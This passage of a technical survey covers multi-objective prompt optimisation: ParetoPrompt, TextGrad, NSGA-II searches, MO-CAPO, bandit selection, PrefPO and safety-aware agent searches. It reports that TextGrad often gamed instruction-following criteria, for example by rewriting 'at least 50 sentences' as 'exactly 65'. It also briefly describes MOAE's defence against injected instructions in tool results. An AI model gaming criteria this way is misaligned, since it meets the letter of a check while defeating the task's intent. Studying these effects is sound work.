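| R-IPO | IPO loss, preferring the prompt with the higher sum | 1,166 (241) |
| HVI | Increase in hypervolume | 1,429 (153) |
| InstOptima | Evolutionary search | 1,838 (228) |
| ParetoPrompt, DPO version | Dominance | 2,007 (242) |
| ParetoPrompt, IPO version | Dominance | 2,406 (361) |

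R-IPO is the most informative comparison because it uses the same IPO loss and differs mainly in how it treats each pair. Replacing the sum with dominance and adding the third loss doubled the hypervolume. ParetoPrompt's lead over InstOptima is less certain. The DPO version is ahead by less than one standard deviation, and three runs are too few to be confident about the IPO version's lead of 568.

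The product does poorly here, although it came first in *MORL-Prompt*. The two results are compatible because *MORL-Prompt* measured how balanced the typical output was, whereas a hypervolume over 64 prompts is also higher when the prompts cover many different trade-offs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested text classification with RoBERTa-large on four datasets, optimising for accuracy and the grammatical quality of the prompt. The IPO version of ParetoPrompt had the highest hypervolume on two datasets, and another version did on a third. On the fourth, the reward based on hypervolume was slightly better (36.2 against 35.3).

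They then replaced the grammar score in training with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but kept the grammar score for the final test. On film reviews, the hypervolume fell from 76.5 to 54.4 for summed rewards and from 83.0 to 68.3 for ParetoPrompt's IPO version. Rescaling a score without changing its order does not affect dominance, which helps explain the smaller loss. But perplexity and the grammar score also rank many prompts differently, with a rank correlation of only −0.47, so using dominance cannot prevent all of the loss.

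The method needs many calls to the task model. Each style-transfer run used two reviews per iteration, four prompts per review and 128 outputs per prompt for 10,000 iterations, or 10.24 million outputs in total. At a hundredth of a cent per output, one run would cost about $1,000. The experiment was practical because the models were small and old, but this also limits what it shows about current models, which can follow a readable instruction and may gain less from five odd tokens.

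Dominance also becomes less informative as the number of objectives grows. If the scores on $n$ objectives are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random prompts dominates the other is $2^{1-n}$. That is 50% for two objectives, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. Conflict between the objectives makes dominance even rarer. Pairs in which neither prompt dominates go to the third loss, which gives the writer no information about how to improve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest looser definitions of dominance.

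The problem was not yet serious in a preliminary test that added conciseness as a fourth objective. The IPO version reached a hypervolume of 30,861, compared with 16,895 for R-IPO and 6,279 for summed rewards. The test did not include InstOptima.

### MODPO's loss for a prompt writer

ParetoPrompt has no weight vector, but a developer who wants particular weights could train a prompt writer with MODPO's loss. The developer would compute the log-ratio gap from the writer's probabilities and the margin from the average scores of the task model's replies with each prompt. Human comparisons are unnecessary, because the search already scores every prompt on every objective and the random-label trick can use those scores directly. The best writer would be the one that Trivedi and colleagues derived for a trained prompter, with a weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

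So the preference loss carries over to the prompt writer, but not to the prompt. Its gradient changes how likely the writer is to produce a given string, but cannot improve the string. The writer is also limited to the behaviours that prompts can produce in the fixed task model.

In MODPO, the penalty for drift keeps the model's replies close to those of the reference model, but here it keeps the prompts close to those the untrained writer would have produced. This mainly helps to keep the prompts readable. The replies may still change a great deal, because a small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. A developer who wants to limit drift in the replies has to measure it separately.

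Training a writer also requires pairs of prompts to compare. MODPO could use existing human judgements such as those in BeaverTails, but Zhao and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted general dataset of prompts, because the best prompt depends on the task and the model. This is why ParetoPrompt generates its pairs during training and needs so many calls to the task model.

*Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2026) instead builds its own preference dataset. The paper first identifies qualities that make prompts work well across models, then uses a small language model to generate pairs of better and worse prompts. Training a prompt writer called MePO on these pairs removes the need for online search on each new task. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across a range of tasks and models. However, a fixed dataset like this reflects what makes a prompt good in general,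 so a developer who cares about a particular trade-off, such as helpfulness against harmlessness in one assistant, would still need to compare prompts on that assistant.

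## Written criticism as a substitute for gradients

Training a prompt writer takes many scored prompts. A less demanding option is to show a capable language model the current prompt and some of the resulting replies, and ask what should change. Researchers call the resulting criticism a *textual gradient*. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) traces the term to Pryzant and colleagues, whose 2023 method ProTeGi uses such criticisms to edit prompts. The approach requires no training and needs only black-box access.

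### The TextGrad loop

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, built a general framework for this, modelled on the software that computes gradients for neural networks. Each round has four steps:

1. The task model answers a few training questions using the current prompt.
2. A language model criticises the answers, usually with the correct ones at hand.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the criticism, and suggests edits to the prompt.
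4. A language model rewrites the prompt to include those edits.

In one test, GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and GPT-3.5-turbo answered object-counting questions. The starting prompt instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to think step by step. After 12 rounds of three questions each, the prompt instructed it to list every item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Accuracy had risen from 77.8% to 91.9%. On grade-school mathematics, it rose from 72.9% to 81.1%.

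The analogy is with the chain rule of calculus, which finds how a parameter affects the loss by combining the parameter's effect on the output with the output's effect on the loss. Step 2 stands for the derivative of the loss with respect to the answer, step 3 for the derivative with respect to the prompt, and step 4 for the update. Where ordinary training would add up the gradients from several examples, TextGrad puts the criticisms one after another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call all this a metaphor, but the notation has stuck. A recent survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), writes the update as

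$$p_{t+1}=p_t\oplus g(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the prompt, $g(p_t)$ is the criticism and $\oplus$ means that a language model makes the edit. The symbol resembles addition but follows none of its rules, and the formula has no step size.

TextGrad can also handle several objectives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to design drug molecules that bind strongly to a protein and also have the general properties of a usable drug. These aims conflict, because larger molecules tend to bind better and smaller ones are easier for the body to absorb. The evaluating model received both scores and wrote one criticism. Both scores improved for all 58 target proteins, but the user had no weight vector to set, so the balance between them depended on the language model.

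### Does criticism behave like a gradient?

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of the gradient analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, Web of Lies logic puzzles, and arithmetic with invented operators. Versions of the method that accepted every prompt rewrite had 30 runs of ten rounds each, and versions that first tested rewrites on validation questions had five runs.

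Melcer and colleagues tested whether written criticism behaves like a gradient. Working through separate criticisms beat asking for a better prompt in one step only on Web of Lies, although it should help if the chain rule matters. Replacing the correct training answers with wrong ones caused no significant drop in accuracy on any benchmark, although it should produce worse prompts if the criticism points towards lower loss. Leaving the answers out did reduce accuracy on Web of Lies. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after 100 rounds as after the first ten, whereas gradient descent would eventually overfit them. Prompts trained on wrong answers also did not lead the model to reproduce those answers.

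They explain that the criticisms mostly lead to general advice, such as to reason in steps or to keep the answer short enough to finish. This advice does not depend on the answer to any particular question. Asking Claude to improve the prompt, with no training data, raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Criticism of actual answers did better than that request on the arithmetic and on Web of Lies, so it contains some useful information.

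Written criticism can improve a prompt even when it is false. One of the best prompts for Web of Lies stated that every puzzle has a definite answer and told the model never to accept "unknown", although "unknown" is sometimes correct. The rule came from a critic model that had marked an answer wrongly, and it helped because the task model gave up too often. When the criticism included the correct answers, the prompts usually told the model to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". This milder rule was more accurate but worked less well.

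These tests used only one model, and those with few runs could easily miss a large effect. The chance of detecting one was about 79% with 30 runs per version, but only about 12% with five. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Rewriting a prompt that was 74.1% accurate raised its accuracy to 88.9% when the rewrite was based on a wrong answer, but lowered it to 38.5% when it was based on a correct one. Repeated rewriting from failures over-specialised the prompt, which grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 73.2% after 12 steps.

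This conflicts with the absence of overfitting in the Claude experiments, perhaps because the models and tasks differed.

Xu and colleagues test each rewrite before accepting it, measuring its improvement on a batch of failures and its losses on 20 examples that the original prompt handled correctly. The improvement must exceed the losses multiplied by a factor that starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per round. A rewrite that fixes 30% of the failures but breaks three of the 20 other examples passes at first, because 0.30 is more than $1.5\times0.15=0.225$. Ten rounds later the threshold is 0.375, and the same rewrite fails.

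### A judge prompt for four criteria

Multiple objectives can be criticised separately or together. Darshan and Divekar compared the options in *When Gradients Collide* (2026). Their task model scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. They used 160 training examples and 480 test examples from SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert scores. The optimisation could change only the instruction for each criterion, which started as "Rate from 1 to 5".

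Each set-up has a three-letter name. The letters stand for the criticism, the suggested edits and the rewrite, in that order, and each is either S for separate or C for combined. In SSC, for example, each criterion gets its own criticism and suggested edits, and one call then rewrites all four instructions. Each of the four set-ups produces a single prompt that asks for all four scores. A baseline optimises a separate prompt for each criterion and uses four calls to score a summary. An optional check rejects any rewrite that increases the judge's average error on validation data.

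The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', averaged over the four criteria and three runs. The correlation is 1 if the judge orders the summaries exactly as the experts do, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each cell shows the starting prompt's correlation and the best one in 12 steps.

| Set-up | Qwen3, with check | Qwen3, no check | DeepSeek v4, with check |
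|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate prompts | 0.274 → 0.305 | 0.269 → 0.284 | 0.287 → 0.403 |
| SSS | 0.284 → 0.284 | 0.283 → 0.283 | 0.384 → 0.421 |
| SSC | 0.289 → 0.289 | 0.283 → 0.291 | 0.390 → 0.429 |
| SCC | 0.282 → 0.282 | 0.282 → 0.282 | 0.379 → 0.418 |
| CCC | 0.285 → 0.296 | 0.287 → 0.287 | 0.383 → 0.409 |

With Qwen3, no rewrite beat the starting prompt in six of the ten configurations, all of which used joint prompts. The two joint gains are small enough to be luck, since each is the best of 12 steps. Without the check, rewriting often made results worse. SSC rose to 0.291 at step 2, then fell to 0.184 by step 7.

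### Diluted criticism

Darshan and Divekar attribute the poor results to two separate problems. One is that criticism loses focus when a model suggests edits for all four criteria together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well each set of suggestions focused on a given criterion, from 1 to 10. The average was 9.0 when the model wrote suggestions for each criterion separately and 3.7 when it wrote them together. The rewriting model followed the suggestions closely in every set-up, with ratings from 7.8 to 8.8, so ignored suggestions do not explain the poor results.

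Part of the drop comes from the rating scale, which gives a low rating to suggestions that mostly address other criteria. Even four precise pieces of advice, one for each criterion, would therefore get low ratings. The suggestions were also limited to three paragraphs, however many criteria they covered.

The link between focus and results is also weak. With Qwen3 and the check, CCC was the only joint set-up that improved, even though its suggestions were unfocused. With DeepSeek, focus fell from 8.78 to 4.25 when the suggestions were joint, but SCC gained 0.039, the same as SSC.

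Other evidence does suggest that combining criticisms can make them vague. Davari and colleagues sampled several criticisms of the same prompt and had a language model merge them. Accuracy improved as the number of criticisms rose to about six, then declined because the merged versions became generic. Averaging numerical gradients has no such limit, since each extra sample reduces the noise. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by criticising each section of a prompt separately, because it is hard to tell which section a general criticism applies to.

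### Instructions that interfere

SSS and SSC failed with Qwen3 even though their criticism stayed focused, so dilution cannot explain the failure. To find the other cause, Darshan and Divekar took the instruction with the best test score for each criterion from the single-criterion runs and put the four into one prompt. The combined prompt's correlation was 0.220, compared with 0.305 for the separate prompts and 0.284 for the generic starting prompt. They tried five other ways of choosing the instructions, and every combination did worse than the starting prompt.

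With the starting instructions, asking for all four scores in one prompt worked slightly better than asking for each separately. The harm therefore came from the optimised instructions, even though each had worked well alone.

*When Gradients Collide* suggests that long instructions draw attention away from short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction still had about four. But the results for individual criteria only partly fit this explanation. Relevance had the shortest instruction, yet its score rose from 0.208 under the starting prompt to 0.257, while consistency fell from 0.256 to 0.105.

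Interference also occurs when nobody has optimised the criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts a judge gives when it sees all the criteria at once with those it gives when it sees them one at a time. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so the differences were not random variation. The paper's remedy is to train the judge's parameters, which a user with black-box access cannot do.

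Such a user can still make a separate call for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for its main results to avoid halo effects, in which an impression formed on one criterion affects the scores on others. This takes four calls instead of one. An assistant that must be both helpful and harmless does not have this option, because a single reply must satisfy both objectives.

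### The results with a stronger model

The results were quite different with DeepSeek v4. Every joint set-up improved, and the best, SSC, reached 0.429, compared with 0.403 for the four separate prompts. Darshan and Divekar stress that the separate prompts improved the most, by 0.117 compared with at most 0.039 for the joint prompts. But the separate prompts started almost 0.1 lower, since DeepSeek judged better when it gave all four scores together. For someone choosing a judge, the final score matters more than the gain, and all four joint prompts beat the separate ones on final score with a quarter of the calls.

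The failure with Qwen3 therefore does not show that written criticism cannot serve several objectives. The study covers one dataset with three runs per configuration, and a language model graded the focus of the criticism. The experiment that combined the best instructions used only Qwen3, so it is unclear whether the same interference would occur with a stronger judge.

### Embedding criticisms as vectors

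*When Gradients Collide* leaves open whether criticisms could be turned into vectors and then projected the way PCGrad projects gradients. An embedding model would supply the vectors, but these may not show which criticisms oppose each other.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model gave a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation. Across a large set of sentences, every general-purpose model tested gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 for sentences and their negations. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. The embeddings of "Add more examples" and "do not add more examples" would probably point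 in almost the same direction. PCGrad acts only when the cosine is negative, so it would leave both unchanged.

Cao reduced the problem by giving more weight to the dimensions that carry information about negation. This could help detect contradictory criticisms, but it would not make projection meaningful. The inner product of two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. Unlike the inner product of two gradients, it does not predict how a step for one objective will affect the other. A projected embedding would also have to be converted back into text before it could be used to edit a prompt.

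*MAPGD* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings more modestly, to group criticisms. Four language-model agents criticise a prompt's instructions, examples, format and style. The method embeds their criticisms, clusters them by similarity, and has a language model merge each cluster. Agents whose past advice raised validation scores get more weight, but the method only writes these weights into the merging model's prompt and does not multiply the criticisms by them.

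MAPGD counts two criticisms as conflicting if their cosine similarity is below 0.3. In an example about detecting false statements, one criticism was that the prompt did not define "Yes" and "No", and another was that its examples were not varied enough. Their similarity was 0.13, so MAPGD treated them as conflicting. A prompt could easily address both criticisms, and under PCGrad's rule a positive cosine means no conflict. The threshold therefore detects criticisms about different subjects, whether or not they are compatible.

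Sorting them may still help. With GPT-3.5-turbo on four classification tasks, adding the clustering step raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.01 to 0.05. Adding the agent weights as well increased the total gain to 0.03 to 0.08. The tests had only 150 examples per task. On the false-statement task, the full method scored 0.65 in this comparison and 0.71 in the main one. That difference is larger than its lead over ProTeGi, which scored 0.66 in the main comparison.

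Han and colleagues offer a proof that MAPGD converges as fast as stochastic gradient descent. The proof assumes that the merged criticism points, on average, in the direction of a true gradient, and that the loss changes smoothly in the embedding space. Both assumptions would need to be established for text to justify treating written criticism as a gradient. Their experiments also optimise a single score per task, so they do not test whether merging criticisms can balance conflicting objectives.

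## Searching for prompts by selection instead of gradients

An embedded criticism gives no reliable direction for changing a prompt, but a search can work without one. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm repeats the loop of Automatic Prompt Engineer but scores each objective separately. It needs only black-box access, and it can keep compromises that a weighted sum misses.

### NSGA-II on six prompts

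The usual selection algorithm is NSGA-II, which also selected adapters in EvoPref. Suppose a search can keep only three prompts. It already has three and has just generated three more, so it must discard three of the six. A, B and C have the same scores as in the earlier example.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Layer | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | infinite |
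| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | infinite |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.75 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 | |
| F | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3 | |

The algorithm first sorts the prompts into layers. No prompt dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first layer. Once these are removed, no prompt dominates E, which forms the second layer. F is worse than E on both objectives, so it goes into the third.

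The algorithm then fills the available places layer by layer. The first layer has four prompts for three places, so a tie-breaker has to choose. This is the *crowding distance*, which measures how much empty space surrounds a prompt on the front. For each objective, it takes the gap between the prompt's two neighbours and divides it by the range of the whole layer. It then adds up the results:

$$\text{C: }\frac{0.80-0.10}{0.80}+\frac{0.90-0.20}{0.80}=1.75,\qquad \text{D: }\frac{0.90-0.45}{0.80}+\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80}=1.00.$$

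A and B are at the ends of the front and count as infinitely far from their neighbours, so selection always keeps them. It keeps C over D because C has more space around it. An equally weighted sum would have kept A, B and D.

To choose each parent for a new prompt, the algorithm draws two survivors at random and takes the one in the better layer, or the less crowded one if they tie. EvoPref blended the parents' adapters and added noise, whereas a prompt search has a language model combine the parents' text and then, in a second request, reword the result in place of random mutation. If A is "Answer every question in full" and B is "Refuse any question that mentions danger", the model might combine them into "Answer in full unless the answer would help someone cause harm". A combined prompt may score very differently from its parents, so the search has to run the task model to score it. If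 the new prompt scores 0.7 on both objectives, it dominates C and pushes C into the second layer. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

### Accuracy against length

*InstOptima* (2023) was an early application of NSGA-II to prompts, with task performance, prompt length and perplexity as its three objectives. It has separate operations for instructions and for worked examples, and it gives the language model the parent prompts' scores. It came second to ParetoPrompt in the restaurant-review test described earlier.

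*MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) used two objectives, accuracy and prompt length in tokens. The task was to classify film reviews in Portuguese as positive or negative. GPT-4o mini combined and reworded ten prompts over ten generations. The baseline was a version of EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method that selects for accuracy alone.

| Task model | Worked examples | EvoPrompt's most accurate prompt | MOPrompt's most accurate prompt |
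|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Yes | 82%, 20 tokens | 81%, 13 tokens |
| Gemma-2B | No | 87%, 19 tokens | 85%, 12 tokens |
| Sabiazinho-3 | Yes | 97%, 16 tokens | 97%, 11 tokens |
| Sabiazinho-3 | No | 96%, 18 tokens | 96%, 11 tokens |

With worked examples on Sabiazinho-3, a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese, MOPrompt matched the best accuracy with 31% fewer tokens (11 instead of 16), but it never found a more accurate prompt. Five tokens is a small reduction because the full input also contains an entire film review and the worked examples, which the count of 11 cannot include. The search and the final scores used the same 100 reviews, so the accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

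### Spending less on weak prompts

Prompt length is an incomplete measure of cost because a short instruction can lead to a long reply. In MO-CAPO, Büssing and colleagues count the tokens in both directions and weight them by price:

$$\text{cost}(p)=w_{\text{in}}\,\overline{\text{tok}}_{\text{in}}(p)+w_{\text{out}}\,\overline{\text{tok}}_{\text{out}}(p),$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. For Mistral-3.2-24B, they use prices of 0.08 US dollars per million input tokens and 0.32 per million output tokens. If worked examples bring the input to 500 tokens and the answer takes five, a million calls cost about 42 dollars. If the input is only 50 tokens but asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the model writes 200 tokens, a million calls cost 68 dollars.

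In their tests, the output price mattered less than this suggests. On Qwen3-30B, ignoring it barely changed the quality of the Pareto front. Ignoring the input price more than doubled the input length on one task and more than tripled it on another. A search can shorten a prompt directly, but it can change the length of the reply only through the prompt's wording.

MO-CAPO saves most of its budget by stopping the evaluation of weak prompts early. It divides 300 development examples into blocks of 30 and runs each new prompt on one block. It then compares the new prompt with the front prompt whose scores on the same examples are closest. If the front prompt dominates, the evaluation stops, though the rejected prompt can still serve as a parent. Otherwise MO-CAPO runs the new prompt on more blocks and repeats the comparison, until the prompt is rejected or has covered every block on which all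 the front prompts have been evaluated. Comparing it with only one front prompt lowers the risk of rejecting a good prompt after bad luck on a few examples. The average prompt used about 90 examples instead of 300, and the same budget covered up to 5.7 times as many prompts.

The main experiment covered three open-weight models and four tasks: sorting news by topic, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, grade-school mathematics and programming. Each run had a budget of 7.5 million tokens. The baseline was a version of NSGA-II that used the same operations to write prompts but evaluated each prompt in full. The quality measure, *noisy R2*, simulates a user's choice of prompt. For each of 500 weightings of accuracy and cost, it selects the prompt that is best on the development data under the Tchebyshev rule, then scores that prompt on test data.

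MO-CAPO had the best result in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The baseline was best in three, and the original instructions, without any search, were best in one. At least four of the eight wins were by 0.005 or less, which is within the variation between runs. The gain in speed is clearer. In one case, MO-CAPO needed fewer than two million tokens to reach a quality that took the baseline about three times as many. Its most accurate prompts were about as accurate as those of CAPO and GEPA, with no statistically significant difference, so also searching for prompts that need less compute did not noticeably reduce the best accuracy.

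*CRAFT* (2026) also limits evaluations. In each round, it evaluates only the candidates closest to an optimistic estimate of the Pareto front between accuracy and prompt length, then keeps a fixed number of prompts spread along that front.

### Why fronts shrink on new data

Selection favours lucky prompts as well as good ones. Suppose a search tests 20 prompts on 100 examples each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the errors are independent, the top scorer will average about 87.5% on the test but only 80% on new data. With two noisy objectives, these 20 equally good prompts will form an apparent front of three or four prompts on average. Running every prompt on the same examples reduces the problem, because a hard example then lowers all the scores.

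Accuracy on new data can fall even when a search keeps the best-scoring prompt found so far. *SAGE* (2026) replaces its current prompt only if a new one has a higher measured score, which guarantees only that the measured score never falls.

The expensive prompts on a front between accuracy and cost are the most doubtful, because they are there only for their higher measured accuracy, which has more error than measured cost. Suppose a 100-token prompt scores 84% on the development data and a 300-token prompt scores 86%, so both are on the front. If both then score 83% on test data, the short prompt dominates the long one, and a user who chose the long one pays for 200 extra tokens with no gain in accuracy. The hypervolume on test data does not reveal this, since a dominated prompt adds nothing to it.

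Büssing and colleagues therefore calculate the hypervolume twice. The optimistic version uses only the prompts that are still non-dominated on the test data, and the pessimistic version uses only those that don't dominate any other prompt. In the example, the optimistic version would use the short prompt and the pessimistic version the long one. For the NSGA-II baseline, the two versions differed by at most 0.064, on hypervolumes between 0.40 and 1.04. The differences for MO-CAPO were also mostly small, except in news sorting and programming. MO-CAPO's pessimistic hypervolume was higher than the baseline's optimistic one in 5 of the 12 combinations, and the reverse was true in one. This is stronger evidence for MO-CAPO than its eight wins on noisy R2.

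Very small development sets can do more damage. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) optimised prompts for GPT-4o-mini on 30 difficult arithmetic problems and tested them on 50 others. The model solved 62.4% of the test problems with the starting prompt, but only 34.0% with a prompt optimised by GEPA, which uses Pareto selection to improve a single score. MAGE adds a memory of past runs, an adaptive grader and selection on several objectives, and the model solved 46.4% with its prompts. With a fixed instruction for mathematical reasoning and no search, the model solved 70.0%. Overfitting may not be the only cause of the drop. The model solved only about a third of the training problems with the starting prompt, so these were evidently harder than the test problems or graded differently.

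Singh also varied the number of new prompts per round in a version that added only the multi-objective selection. Increasing this from three to five raised average accuracy from 39.3% to 55.6%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The result for five prompts comes from only three runs, so the size of both changes is uncertain. The variation between runs is still a good reason to repeat a search before trusting its best prompt.

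### Choosing from a fixed list

A developer may already have a list of candidate prompts and only need to choose among them. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which each trial of an option gives a noisy payoff. Each trial consists of running one prompt on one random example and scoring the reply on every objective, and the number of trials is fixed in advance. The goal is either to find the list's Pareto set or to find the prompt that does best on a main objective while meeting a minimum on the others.

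Suppose the goal is to use 180 trials to find the most helpful of the six prompts above that have a harmlessness of at least 0.35. GENSEC, the algorithm for this goal, can divide the trials into three rounds of 60. In the first round, each prompt gets ten trials. GENSEC then ranks the prompts that seem to meet the minimum by helpfulness, and puts the rest below them in order of harmlessness. If the measurements are accurate, the ranking is C, E, B, F, D, A. The top three get 20 trials each in the second round, and the top two, C and E, get 30 each in the last. C and E each get 60 trials in total, twice as many as in an equal split.

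Li and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of returning the wrong prompt. With $K$ prompts, $B$ trials and $d$ numbers describing each prompt, the chance is at most

$$48\,\lceil\log_2 K\rceil\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c_1}{dH}\left\lfloor\frac{B}{\lceil\log_2 K\rceil}\right\rfloor\right),\qquad H=\max_{x\neq x^{*}}\frac{1}{\Delta(x)^2},$$

where $c_1$ is a constant and $x^{*}$ is the right answer. The gap $\Delta(x)$ measures how hard it is to confuse prompt $x$ with $x^{*}$. It takes the larger of two shortfalls, that of $x$ from the minimum and that of $x$ from $x^{*}$ on the main objective, but it cannot exceed the margin by which $x^{*}$ meets the minimum. In the example, C meets the minimum by 0.10 and E is 0.05 less helpful than C, so the smallest gap is 0.05 and $H$ is 400. If E were only 0.025 less helpful, $H$ would be 1,600, and the same certainty would take about four times as many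 trials.

The proof assumes that the expected scores are a linear function of the $d$ numbers, and it requires at least $45\,d\,\lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ trials, or $315\,d$ for a list of 100 prompts. The experiments allowed three to ten trials per prompt, or at most 1,000 for the longest list, so they could meet this requirement only if $d$ were three or less. The version that used prompt features also replaced the linear function with a small neural network. The experimental results therefore have to be judged without the proof.

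In these experiments, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B summarised news articles, and the two objectives were overlap with a reference summary and brevity. When brevity had a required minimum, a chosen prompt scored zero if it fell more than 10% short. In the two best of the four combinations of model and dataset, GENSEC recovered more than 80% and more than 90% of the best prompt's score. Giving every prompt an equal number of trials recovered between 20% and 50%. The advantage was smaller when the goal was to find the Pareto set. With eight or ten trials per prompt, elimination recovered about 90% of the true hypervolume, compared with the low to mid 80s for equal trials. A likely reason is that a prompt that clearly misses the minimum scores zero, whereas leaving one prompt out of the Pareto set reduces the hypervolume only slightly if a similar prompt is included.

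### Preferences without gradients

DPO turns each comparison into a gradient step. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) uses comparisons to decide which prompt to rewrite. The user supplies a starting prompt and a written description of good output. In each of 15 rounds, the method draws two prompts from a pool, and the task model produces output with each. A language model compares the outputs without seeing the prompts, picks the better one and gives written feedback. A language model then uses the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The method does not use token probabilities, a reference model or derivatives.

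PrefPO averaged 87.5% on nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o answering the questions and GPT-5 comparing outputs and rewriting prompts. This was about the same as the best alternative, MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples and averaged 87.3%. GEPA averaged 87.0% and TextGrad 85.0%. Without the correct answers to the training questions, PrefPO's average fell to 83.9%. Its score on resolving ambiguous pronouns fell much further, from 81.8% to 67.7%, and more training questions did not help. Singhal and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 could not reliably pick the better output.

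They also tried choosing pairs by Elo rating, the system used in chess, which infers a hidden score from wins and losses much as the Bradley-Terry formula does. On a set of difficult instruction-following prompts, this version passed 81.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for random pairs. They attribute the lower pass rate to basing each rating on too few comparisons.

TextGrad did slightly better on that test, at 84.5%, but often by gaming the criteria. In one prompt, it changed "at least 50 sentences" to "exactly 65". A language-model judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for this and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than either rate.

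PrefPO uses a single overall preference, so the weight given to each criterion depends on the model that makes the comparison. A developer who wanted a Pareto front could instead collect a separate preference on each objective, and count a prompt as better only if it was preferred on all of them. This would apply ParetoPrompt's rule to comparisons instead of scores.

### Safety as an objective

MAGE includes safety among its selection objectives, but Singh reports no safety scores. Two other searches from 2026 did measure safety, although both change more than a prompt's wording.

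*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs a new search for every request. The system is an agent, meaning a language model that plans and uses tools. The search rewrites a short text containing the agent's instructions for planning, checking its work and stopping. The agent first carries out the request with a default text. In each of two further rounds, a language model writes three new texts, one for each objective: completing the task, using tools properly and resisting untrusted instructions hidden in tool results. An archive keeps every attempt that no other attempt dominates. At the end, a fixed rule picks an attempt that is no worse than the first on the task or on safety.

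The baselines were seven independent attempts and a search that ranks attempts by an equally weighted sum. The results are for travel planning, where higher task scores and lower risk scores are better.

| Attempt returned | Gemma-4-31B: task | Gemma-4-31B: risk | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.748 | 0.304 | 0.631 | 0.275 |
| Best of seven | 0.816 | 0.280 | 0.705 | 0.244 |
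| Weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.207 | 0.643 | 0.280 |
| MOAE, balanced | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.726 | 0.179 |
| MOAE, safest | 0.650 | 0.063 | 0.538 | 0.022 |

The safest attempts had very low risk but did worse on the task than a single attempt, so there is a trade-off between safety and task performance. A developer can choose between the last two rows without repeating the search. Only a little of MOAE's lead over the weighted sum comes from the archive, since removing it on Gemma reduced the gain in task score from 0.096 to 0.087 and the fall in risk from 0.096 to 0.079. In a separate test with planted attacks on Qwen3-30B, the attack success rate fell from 9.4% (six of 64 attacks) to zero.

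MOAE uses about seven times as many tokens per request as a single attempt. It also suits only tasks the agent can rehearse. An agent that sends emails or makes payments cannot make seven attempts and discard six, unless it practises in a simulation first.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) searches over the whole program that builds a model's prompts, calls the model and reads its replies. A coding agent, Claude Code, rewrites the program about 100 times per task and can read every earlier version with its scores and logs. The search ranks programs by a weighted sum of three objectives, accuracy, safety and token use, in which 1,000 extra tokens offset a gain of one percentage point in accuracy.

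The safety score is the average of the rate of refusing unsafe requests and the rate of helping with harmless ones, so a program that refused everything would score 0.5. A search for accuracy alone reached 0.569 for safety. MoMHa reached 0.781 and was also more accurate (0.539 against 0.478). Some of the safety gain came from handwritten safety guidance for each task, and MoMHa scored 0.716 without it. TextGrad, which changed only the prompts, reached 0.747.

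MoMHa succeeds with a weighted sum, but its coding agent uses the sum only to rank the results and reads the three scores separately. Mukherjee and Tanjim did not try ranking the same programs by dominance, so their experiments do not show whether dominance or the weighted sum is the better rule.

### Limits of selection

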